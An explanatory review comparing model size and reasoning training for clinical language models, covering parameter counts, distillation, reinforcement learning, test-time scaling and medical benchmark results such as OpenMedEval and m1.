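# Reasoning versus model size in language models for clinical tasks

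## What size and reasoning mean in a medical language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer medical exam questions and suggest a diagnosis from a written patient case. The strongest run on their makers' servers, so a hospital has to send patient details outside to use one. Many hospitals cannot do that. In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA restricts where health information may go, and Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, point out that a system running on the hospital's own machines is often the only kind a clinical team can use. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, a test of 172 openly available models, treat local operation as a precondition for responsible use. The hospital may therefore be limited to a model of about 9 to 30 billion parameters. It then needs to know how much less accurate that model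 is than a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of the day, and whether a small model that reasons step by step reduces the gap.

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A 9B model has nine billion. At 16 bits each, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes, so a 27B model needs about 54 GB of graphics memory before it processes any patient records. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671B parameters and would need about 1.3 terabytes at that precision. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, judge it too large for clinics with limited computing equipment. Memory limits can also rule out much smaller models. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study of questions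 about breast cancer patients' records, two of the sixteen candidate models were excluded before testing because they did not fit into 160 GB.

Developers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing its parameters less precisely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that store most of their parameters at 4.25 bits each. This lets the smaller model, which has 20.9 billion parameters, run on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

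### Total and active parameters

Google's MedGemma 27B, a model adapted to medicine, uses all its parameters for every token, the word piece in which a model reads and writes. Many newer models use a design called "mixture of experts", in which only a fraction of the parameters are used for each token. In GPT-OSS 20B, the smaller OpenAI model, each layer contains 32 small networks, the experts. For every token, a router scores all 32, the four with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. The other 28 are idle for that token, but they have to stay in memory because the next token may use them.

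The experts hold 19.1B of the model's 20.9B parameters. The four active experts out of 32 hold an eighth of that 19.1B, or 2.4B, and the parts that every token passes through add another 1.2B, so 3.6B parameters are active.

The two counts can rank the same models in opposite orders, as the sizes that Nananukul and Kejriwal list for current open models show.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
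|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9B | 9B | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21B | 3.6B | 17% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27B | 27B | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35B | 3B | 9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117B | 5.1B | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 13B | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600B | 49B | 3% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has ten times as many parameters as MedGemma 27B but uses half as many for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B has fewer parameters than the 35B version but uses three times as many for each token.

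The total parameter count determines whether a model fits on the hospital's hardware, while the active count largely determines how fast it runs and what each answer costs. DeepSeek V4 Flash has only 13B active parameters, but its 284B total parameters take at least 142 GB even at four bits each. The total is also the better guide to a model's knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a wide range of models on some 1,300 factual questions, graded by obscurity. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

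"Small" has no agreed meaning. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, use it for models of up to 4B parameters and call anything from 27B upwards large, so the largest model many hospitals could run counts as large. Munim and colleagues count a 120B model as "on-device". Makers of closed models mostly do not publish their sizes. Nananukul and Kejriwal pair a small and a large model from the same company, but in two of six pairs they had to rely on the company's marketing for the label "large". They added open models of known size as a check.

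### What more parameters buy and what reasoning adds

The best-supported advantage of a larger model is that it stores more facts. A model can work out some facts from others, but it has to store many of them. Li's example is the year an institution was founded. If a model knows only that the year is between 1500 and 2025, it needs about nine more bits of information to identify which of the roughly 500 possible years is correct, and no improvement in training removes that need. Estimates of storage capacity range from two to four bits per parameter. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also uses the lower figure, but this is not independent confirmation because both take it from the same experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. At two bits per parameter, a 9B model can hold at most 18 billion bits, and grammar and skills take up some of that capacity.

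Across 93 open models, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion, Li found that the share of correct answers rises with the logarithm of size. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore adds about as many percentage points as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. Li's questions covered facts such as founding years and little-known computer scientists. Knowledge of rare diseases and seldom-used drugs probably follows the same pattern, since the limit is how much a model can store, but Li did not test it.

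Larger models may also make better use of long inputs, such as a patient record that runs to hundreds of pages, but the evidence for this is thinner. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the base version of V4 Pro leads the company's other base models on long-input tests, although V4 Flash accepts inputs of the same length, a million tokens. The length a model accepts is a design choice and has little to do with its size. Ministral 8B, for example, accepts as much text as Mistral Large 3, which has 675B parameters. One would expect size to help a model find the relevant potassium value in a long record, but not to help it accept the record.

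A general model answers straight away, or writes out a few steps if the prompt asks for them. A reasoning model has had further training, either on worked solutions from a larger model or with rewards for correct final answers, and it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. This increases the computation it spends on the question without changing its parameters, because each token it writes requires another pass through the network, and each pass can draw on everything written so far. For example, the model can list several candidate diagnoses, check each against the laboratory values and return to one it had dismissed.

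A model's token budget is the amount of text it may use this way, and test-time scaling means raising accuracy by raising that budget. GPT-OSS 20B has three reasoning levels. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy rose from 56.8% at the low level to 71.5% at the high one. Longer reasoning takes more time and computing, which can offset the savings from using a small model. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's multiple-choice test, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, while the eleven other models in their cost table used between 1,600 and 2,600.

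DeepSeek's account of its two V4 models fits this distinction. V4 Flash scores lower than V4 Pro on knowledge tests, which DeepSeek attributes to Flash's smaller parameter count, but comes close to Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget.

### The tests

How much a model gains from stored facts or from reasoning varies between medical tests. The most common tests use multiple-choice questions from medical exams. MedQA-USMLE questions come from the US licensing exam and mostly describe a patient, while MedMCQA questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and tend to ask for a single fact. When researchers withhold the answer choices, the model must write its own answer, which a second model compares with the key.

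A full-information case gives the model all the patient's information at once. Munim and colleagues used 207 radiology case reports of this type, each with the clinical history, the imaging findings and a list of possible diagnoses to choose from. Interactive diagnosis starts from little more than the chief complaint. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built ROUNDS-Bench from 468 cases. In it, a simulated patient releases each further symptom, examination finding or test result only when the model requests it. HealthBench consists of realistic conversations with patients and health professionals, in which a judge grades the model's free-form reply. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn that such grades can vary with the judge.

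### Four comparisons and the crossover

When researchers report that a small model has caught up with a large one, the two models may differ in more than size. Bi and colleagues, for instance, compared small reasoning models such as Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 Reasoning with much larger general models. Because these models differ in both size and training, the result is the gain from reasoning minus the loss from being small, and this comparison can't be used to measure either one separately.

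When both models reason, as GPT-OSS 20B and 120B do, the difference in their performance is closer to the effect of size alone. This comparison matters most to the hospital because today's frontier models routinely reason. The hospital would no longer choose a large model that doesn't, so a small model's win over one is less relevant to its decision.

Comparing models of the same size with and without reasoning isolates the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek V4 makes this easy because each of its models can run without thinking or in either of two thinking modes. A large gain in the small model shows that reasoning helps it, but not whether the large model would gain just as much.

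Comparing a new small model with an old large one mostly measures progress over time. Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, as training data and methods improve. The older model usually also predates reasoning training, so the two differ in size, age and reasoning.

A crossover is the point at which the smaller model's accuracy equals or passes that of the larger one on the same test. A single crossover establishes little, as OpenAI's results for its two models show. On GPQA, the 20B model at its high reasoning level scored 71.5%, above the 120B model's 67.1% at its low level. With both at the high level, the larger model led with 80.1%. On HealthBench, the 20B model scored lower even at its high level, with 42.5% against 53.0% for the 120B model at its low level.

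The same happens across generations. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA-USMLE, compared with 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. On MedMCQA the two were nearly level, at 74.1% and 73.7%. The 9B model was also 9.7 percentage points behind Qwen 3.7 Plus, a current model from the same maker, on MedMCQA, which its lead over GPT-4 on MedQA-USMLE would not have predicted.

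Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula use a looser standard than a crossover. Their equivalency point is where the smaller model's accuracy is within one 95% confidence interval of the larger model's, typically one to four points away. This interval is wider when there are fewer questions. On the 207 cases of Munim and colleagues, a score near 81% has an interval almost eleven points wide, so two models can look equivalent despite a clinically important difference. On the 1,273 questions of MedQA-USMLE, a score near 92% has an interval about three points wide.

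Researchers disagree about what a hospital loses by choosing a smaller model that reasons. Bi and colleagues argue that reasoning can replace size, because reasoning models of modest size perform about as well as far larger general ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that size is still the deciding factor, because in nearly every company's range the larger model does better, and its lead grows when the answer choices are removed. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula argue that reasoning can replace size only within limits, because extra reasoning improves results for some models and tasks and worsens them for others.

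## How reasoning is added to a small model

Developers can add reasoning to a small model when they train it, when they run it, or both. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (December 2024) describes training a medical model in two stages on 40,000 medical problems with known answers. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate long worked solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the second, it answered problems itself and a verifier rewarded the correct answers. The 8B version gained about eight percentage points on medical tests. Later projects follow this pattern, using one or both stages, and some add techniques that leave the parameters unchanged and use more computation on each question.

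### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from text that a larger model (the teacher) has written. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer to a question. The developer joins the question, reasoning and answer into one text and trains the student to predict it token by token. At each position, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's token more likely by reducing a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability. The penalty is 2.3 when the probability is 10% and 0.7 when it is 50%. After enough training, the student responds to a new question as the teacher would, with a long chain of thought.

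In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how little reasoning text a medical model needs for training. They started with about 196,000 exam and research questions and removed every one that either the 7B or the 32B version of Qwen2.5, an open general model from Alibaba, answered correctly, which left just under 38,000. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a solution to each but got almost four in ten wrong, so the team kept only the 23,000 or so that ended in the correct answer. From these they picked 1,000 that covered medical specialties and source exams more evenly. They fine-tuned the 7B model on both sets, and the 32B model on the 1,000 only. The 7B runs took minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, and the 32B run took a few hours on sixteen.

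The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The average covers ten medical test sets, including the two shown separately. The untrained Qwen2.5 models were prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Reasoning training | Average | MedQA-USMLE | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 53.4 | 64.5 | 56.1 |
| m1 7B | 1,000 examples | 57.8 | 71.0 | 58.3 |
| m1 7B | 23,000 examples | 60.3 | 75.8 | 62.5 |
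| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | both stages | 57.5 | 71.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | none | 61.0 | 74.9 | 64.3 |
| m1 32B | 1,000 examples | 68.2 | 83.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | none | 61.2 | 76.4 | 66.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | both stages | 71.1 | 88.9 | 76.8 |

With 23,000 examples, the 7B model came within a point of a general model ten times its size, but larger models gained more from the same training. A thousand examples added a little over four points at 7B and a little over seven at 32B, so the gap between the two sizes grew from 7.6 points to 10.5. Similarly, the 7B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 is four points above Qwen2.5 7B, and the 72B version is ten points above Qwen2.5 72B. The 7B model therefore falls further behind when the larger model is also trained to reason.

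m1's gains don't come from reasoning alone. Its training examples are medical questions, so they teach facts as well as the habit of working through a problem, and the design can't fully separate the two. A thousand examples are probably too few to add much knowledge. At 7B they raised the score by 6.5 points on the mostly case-based MedQA-USMLE and by only 2.2 on the more factual MedMCQA. The larger set of 23,000 examples may well have added facts. One question that Huang and colleagues discuss depends on knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 examples lacked this fact, wrote the longest chain of thought of the three m1 models and still got the answer wrong. The 7B model trained on 23,000 examples and the 32B model both answered correctly after fairly short reasoning.

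The number of examples mattered more than how they were chosen. In a separate set of 7B runs, 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave an average of 54.8%, 1,000 hard, balanced examples gave 56.6%, and 23,000 random examples gave 57.9%.

The teacher's style also carries over. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*, found that HuatuoGPT-o1 writes much shorter reasoning than m1. They attribute this to HuatuoGPT-o1's teacher, GPT-4o, whereas m1 learned from DeepSeek-R1. They also found that the 7B and 8B general-purpose models DeepSeek distilled from R1 did worse on medical questions than other general models of similar size. They suspect that imitation without reinforcement learning failed to pass on R1's ability. That can't be the whole explanation, because m1 also learned from R1 by imitation alone and improved. The medical content of m1's training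 examples is a likelier cause of the difference.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher's text. It needs questions with known answers and a way to check the model's answer against them. For each question the model writes a group of answers, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then scores each answer against the rest of its group. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the score of answer i as

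Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the mean reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the scores.

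If only one of the four answers is correct, it scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from a question it most needs to learn. Cai and colleagues call such a set of answers a zero-advantage group. Questions that depend on a fact the small model never stored will often produce one.

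Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which HuatuoGPT-o1 used, train a second network to predict how much reward to expect and score each answer against that prediction. GRPO scores each answer against the group mean instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

The reliability of the reward depends on how well answers can be checked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, favors rewards computed by a fixed program, which gives the same score every time and takes very little compute. A learned reward model only approximates what the developer wants, and training can push a model toward answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Multiple-choice exams suit a fixed program, since it only has to compare letters. However, a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning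 came before the guess. Free-text diagnoses leave less room for guessing but need a more capable checker that can recognize "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same answer. That checker is usually another language model, which brings back some of the errors that a fixed program avoids. Much of clinical work, such as explaining a poor prognosis, has no answer key.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied both training stages to Qwen2.5 7B in *ClinicalGPT-R1*, using 20,000 real clinical records. A larger model, the teacher, wrote the reasoning for the imitation stage. When it reached the wrong diagnosis, it had to try another path, backtrack, or verify and correct its work. If repeated attempts failed, the team gave it the correct diagnosis and asked for reasoning that led to it. This keeps hard cases in the training data, whereas m1's developers dropped any question that their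 teacher got wrong. But the smaller model then imitates reasoning by a model that already had the answer, and that reasoning may skip the step that makes the case hard.

In the reinforcement stage, the reward was 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0.1 for a wrong one. An answer without reasoning received 0, even when it was correct, so the 0.1 rewarded the model for including reasoning. Another language model judged whether each diagnosis matched the record.

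Lan and colleagues tested ClinicalGPT-R1 on 3,500 cases, 500 from each of seven hospital departments, choosing diseases by diagnostic code so that rare ones were included. The model trained in both stages did better than one trained by imitation alone, beat GPT-4o on the Chinese cases, and roughly matched it on the English ones. The paper's text gives no percentages, so the size of the lead is unclear. The team also built the test itself. GPT-4o was a general model with a step-by-step prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ClinicalGPT-R1 would do against a large reasoning model.

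### Spending more computation on each question

The simplest form of test-time scaling is a larger token budget, which helps only if the model uses the extra tokens. Oh and colleagues tested a range of models at budgets of up to 8,192 tokens on five medical tests with more than 5,500 questions. Models without reasoning training wrote about 500 to 1,000 tokens whatever the limit, and their accuracy soon stopped rising. Most reasoning models gained little on PubMedQA, a fairly easy test in which the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. On harder questions, they wrote more and their accuracy improved more.

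Accuracy for m1 rose with the thinking budget up to about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that the gains levelled off, and Huang and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall. The 32B model led at most budgets on most tests, so extra thinking did not let the 7B models catch up.

A model often stops reasoning well before it reaches its limit. Budget forcing prevents this by replacing the marker that ends the model's reasoning with the word "Wait", so that the model continues. The technique had worked on mathematics problems, where rechecking can reveal an algebra mistake. On medical questions, Huang and colleagues found almost no benefit, however many times they repeated it. It sometimes did harm, because further reasoning can draw on a model's false information as well as its correct information. For example, one model correctly answered that the inferior mesenteric artery stops a fused kidney from rising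 to its normal position. When forced to reconsider, it recalled something false and changed its answer.

Adding the word "Wait" to a model's answers does little by itself to improve its reasoning, even in mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 4B version of Qwen3 before and after reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition. The model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer before this training and 5.7 times after it. When the researchers inserted the word into the earlier version's answers by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. They suggest that training teaches the model where a check is needed, and that a fixed rule can't identify those places.

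The operator can also collect several separate answers instead of one long one and take a majority vote. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. The majority of five attempts is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but reinforces regular ones, such as a wrong fact that the model has stored and tends to repeat in every attempt.

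Oh and colleagues used a variant called the shortest majority vote, which divides the number of votes for an answer by the logarithm of the average length of the attempts that gave it. If six attempts averaging 4,000 tokens favour one diagnosis and five averaging 400 tokens favour another, the scores are 0.72 and 0.83, so the diagnosis with fewer votes wins. The rule is based on the finding that some reasoning models' longer answers are more often wrong.

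One study compared voting with repeated revision by running the 7B versions of m1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 in rounds of 512 tokens, adding "wait" after each round. On PubMedQA, revision lowered both models' accuracy. With more rounds, m1 reached the correct answer at some point more often but gave it as its final answer less often, and voting worked better than a larger token budget. On MedQA-USMLE, m1 did best with an even split between voting and revision. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level exam questions, it did best with revision alone. On medical calculations, both models scored highest when they could write one long, uninterrupted answer.

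These methods also differ in how long the clinician waits. A server can produce several answers at the same time, so voting among them takes little longer than producing one, although it uses more computation. Each round of revision adds to the wait because it can't start until the previous one finishes.

### What reasoning adds when size stays the same

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 offer a cleaner test of reasoning because both have the same 671B architecture. V3 is a general model, and R1 has had additional reasoning training. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the 600 multiple-choice questions of China's 2021 medical licensing exam. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used real patient records from ten Chinese hospitals.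 Both models wrote a diagnosis from the admission note, and specialists graded each diagnosis without knowing which model had written it.

| Test | V3 correct | R1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam, all questions | 558 of 600 (93.0%) | 573 of 597 (96.0%) |
| Exam cases, all | 274 of 294 (93.2%) | 282 of 294 (95.9%) |
| Exam cases, diagnosis | 142 of 149 (95.3%) | 146 of 149 (98.0%) |
| Exam cases, treatment | 70 of 78 (89.7%) | 72 of 78 (92.3%) |
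| Hospital records, diagnosis fully correct | 28 of 47 (59.6%) | 30 of 47 (63.8%) |

R1 scored higher in every row, by between two and five points, but only its lead on the whole exam was statistically significant (P = .02). That lead is slightly overstated, because Wang and colleagues left out of R1's total three questions it did not answer, replying instead that it specialised in mathematics, coding and logic. If these count as errors, its score is 95.5%. The exam also left little room for improvement. V3 missed seven of the 149 diagnosis questions and R1 missed three, so reasoning removed more than half of the errors but raised the score by less than three points.

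On another Chinese qualification exam, R1 scored slightly higher than V3 in three sections, but V3 did better on questions that each present one patient case. R1 also produced more than twice as many tokens (48,575 versus 22,530), according to *Performance of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o, and ChatGPT o1*.

The hospital records are closer to clinical practice than the exam, and both models scored more than 30 points lower on them. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnosis among the seven models they tested (P = .14). But with 47 records, the 95% interval around R1's score extends about 14 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a gain of five or even ten points. They cite an earlier clinical study in which R1 got 60% of diagnoses fully right and again showed no significant gain over V3. Together, these two results make a large benefit unlikely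 but are compatible with a modest one.

Results from other models in the study suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the type of task. GPT-4o, used through Microsoft's Copilot, got 21 of the 47 diagnoses fully right in its standard mode and 30 in its reasoning mode. On questions that required an inference from the discharge summary, such as whether the record contained an error, it scored 58% in standard mode and 87% in reasoning mode. The gap was much smaller on questions that only required extracting information, where all seven models scored above 90%. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the two modes may differ in more than reasoning.

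None of this transfers directly to a 9B model, because a 671B model has more knowledge to reason with. The closest small-scale comparison is between Qwen2.5 and m1, where the gains were larger but included the effect of any medical facts in the training examples.

### New ability or better use of existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it was already capable of producing. If the second view is right, a small model's original training on large amounts of text limits what it can solve, and reinforcement learning can only bring it closer to that limit.

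Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning draws out reasoning ability the base model already has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

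A base model could reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in one set, at least one solution was sound. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve and narrows the range of approaches it tries. They found that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning from the teacher and extend what the student can solve.

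Cai and colleagues think that reinforcement learning can go further if the training data change. They point to the zero-advantage groups, because a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. Their method first finds the problems a model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts. A teacher then writes solutions to about 20 of these, the model trains on them briefly, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows. After three rounds, the share of problems that 7B and 8B models solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for their base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered that share by 0.5 points. The method therefore extended what the models could solve, but part of the gain came from the teacher's solutions, which fits Yue and colleagues' view that distillation can add what reinforcement learning alone does not.

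Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise their 4B model's accuracy on the competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. So the trained model differs from its base in a small number of choices, each of which affects the rest of the answer.

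With 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove that training created new ways of solving problems. It does suggest that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own score over many attempts implies.

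For a hospital, the score on the first attempt matters more than the score over 256, because a clinician can't pick the one correct diagnosis out of 256 suggestions without already knowing it. All three groups find that reinforcement learning improves the first-attempt score. Their experiments used mostly mathematics, with some programming and image problems. Pass@k would not work on a medical multiple-choice test, because a model guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A competition problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that fails may succeed on another try. But a diagnosis may depend on a fact that the small model never stored, which must then come from a teacher's text, more medical training or a reference source that the model can search.

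## The view that reasoning training can replace size

A hospital may not need a large model if training can teach a small one to reason its way to answers that a general model of its size would miss. Bi and colleagues make the broadest case for this. They argue that training for reasoning matters more than parameter count for medical questions, and that it can replace a tenfold or greater increase in size. They say this is because a medical question usually requires several steps of inference. The model has to combine symptoms, history and laboratory values and rule out the alternatives, and matching the question to a familiar pattern is not enough.

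This view can be true even if larger models store more facts. It requires only that most medical questions depend on facts that a model of, say, 14B parameters already stores, so that its errors come mainly from using those facts badly. In that case, a hospital limited to 14B or 32B parameters would lose little by choosing a reasoning model of that size.

### Exam scores of 172 models

OpenMedEval has 326,100 multiple-choice questions in 93 sets. Ninety come from Chinese medical exams at four levels (licensing, attending, associate chief and chief physician). The other three are one each of USMLE questions, kidney-disease questions from a US journal, and health claims that the model must judge true or false. Every model saw the same five worked examples before each question and had to reason, then answer with a single letter. Bi and colleagues rank the models by the plain average of the 93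 scores, so a set of a few hundred questions counts as much as one of several thousand.

Reasoning models took the top ten places, from DeepSeek-R1-70B at 81.8% to the 7B OpenThinker at 63.5%. Phi-4 Reasoning, with 14B parameters, averaged 73.1% and beat Meta's general model Llama-3.1-405B. Bi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training can make up for a 30-fold difference in size. But in their comparison of whole model families, reasoning models matched general ones with only five to ten times as many parameters.

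The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models, with the Chinese exams and the USMLE questions kept apart.

| Model | Parameters | Bi and colleagues' class | Chinese exams | USMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 70B | reasoning | 81.5 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 32B | reasoning | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | reasoning | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 671B | reasoning | 75.5 | 97.0 |
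| Phi-4 Reasoning | 14B | reasoning | 72.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | general | 55.1 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405B | general | 52.0 | 95.0 |

### Language, age and the English scores

All but 453 of the questions are in Chinese, and Phi-4 Reasoning's lead over Llama-3.1-405B comes from the Chinese questions. It is 20.5 points ahead on the Chinese exams and practically level on USMLE, the English exam. A tie between a 14B model and a 405B model still supports the view that reasoning can replace size, but only weakly, because both score about 95% on USMLE, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Llama scores 43 points lower on the Chinese exams than on USMLE, and Phi-4 Reasoning scores 23 points lower, so much of the gap may reflect how well each model handles Chinese.

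Language probably isn't the whole explanation. Qwen3-235B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored only 55.1% on the Chinese exams. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on reasoning text written by the full R1, and it scored almost 30 points higher on those exams than the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The original Llama's weak Chinese was therefore not a fixed limit. However, the text from R1 may have improved the model's Chinese and medical knowledge as well as its reasoning, and these effects can't be separated from the scores alone.

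The distinction between reasoning and general models is also unclear. Bi and colleagues classify Qwen3 and GPT-OSS as general-purpose families, although both can write long chains of thought. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest USMLE score, 97.5%, but its reasoning training did not carry over to the Chinese exams. It is missing from the overall top ten, so it must have averaged less than 63.5%.

The English scores also need caution. The kidney-disease scores of the top ten models all fit a set of 79 questions, which leaves 374 for USMLE. Five of the ten USMLE scores fit 374 questions exactly, such as DeepSeek-R1-32B's 77.27%, which is 289 correct answers. The other five are all whole or half percentages, such as 97.00%, which no number of correct answers out of 374 gives. The five models with exact scores got between 25% and 56% on the kidney-disease questions, and the other five got between 75%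 and 82%. Bi and colleagues state that every model answered every question, but this pattern suggests that the two groups did not take the English test under the same conditions. Phi-4 Reasoning and Llama-3.1-405B both have rounded scores, so their tie may be sound, but the 18-point gap between the 70B and 32B versions of R1 is less trustworthy.

The models' ages also matter. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Microsoft released Phi-4 Reasoning about nine months later. If ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, as in the estimate Li cites, nine months of general progress would account for a factor of about six in size, leaving reasoning to account for a factor of roughly five. The result of this rough calculation is closer to the five- to tenfold figure from the family comparison than to the 30-fold one.

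Some models may also have seen the exam questions in training. To check, Bi and colleagues compared scores on the 2017–2020 licensing exams with those on the 2021–2024 exams. If memorized questions explained the results, models should do better on the older exams, which have had more time to circulate. Instead, 157 of 168 models did better on the newer ones. The newer exams may be easier, though, and Bi and colleagues say they can't exclude memorization.

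### The token cap and the smaller R1's lead

Each model had to finish within 2,048 tokens, and an answer cut off before the final answer letter counted as wrong. Such a cap hurts reasoning models most. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4 Reasoning wrote about 6,100 tokens per problem on basic mathematics. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5%. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), Qwen3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of GPQA's science questions even with 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, a general model.

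The cap may therefore have lowered the reasoning models' scores in OpenMedEval and understated their lead over general models. The size of the effect is unclear because Bi and colleagues did not count cut-off answers for each model. They do report that R1-family models gave a bare letter, as instructed, in 99.2% of cases, so on average few of those models' answers could have been cut off.

The cap may also help explain the study's strangest result. DeepSeek-R1-70B learned from the full R1 but scored higher, at 81.8% against 76.0%. The 5.8-point difference (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6) is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller model did better on 61 sets, worse on 29, and tied on three.

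Nearly four-fifths of the 70B model's overall lead comes from the 32 exam sets for chief physicians. It scored higher on every one of them, by 13.3 points on average, while its lead on the other 61 sets averages about two points. The full R1 was ahead by 3.7 points on the licensing exams and by 3.5 points on the health claims.

Bi and colleagues offer three possible causes and do not choose between them:

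- The full R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37B of its parameters per token, while the 70B model uses all of its own. But this should hold the full model back on every exam, and it led on the licensing ones.
- DeepSeek may have trained the two models on different mixes of tasks, with more medical material for the smaller one. Bi and colleagues give no direct evidence for this.
- Errors may build up over the long chains of thought that larger models write. This fits the pattern better if the chief-physician questions call for longer reasoning. They are certainly longer themselves, at 278 tokens on average against 156 for the licensing exams.

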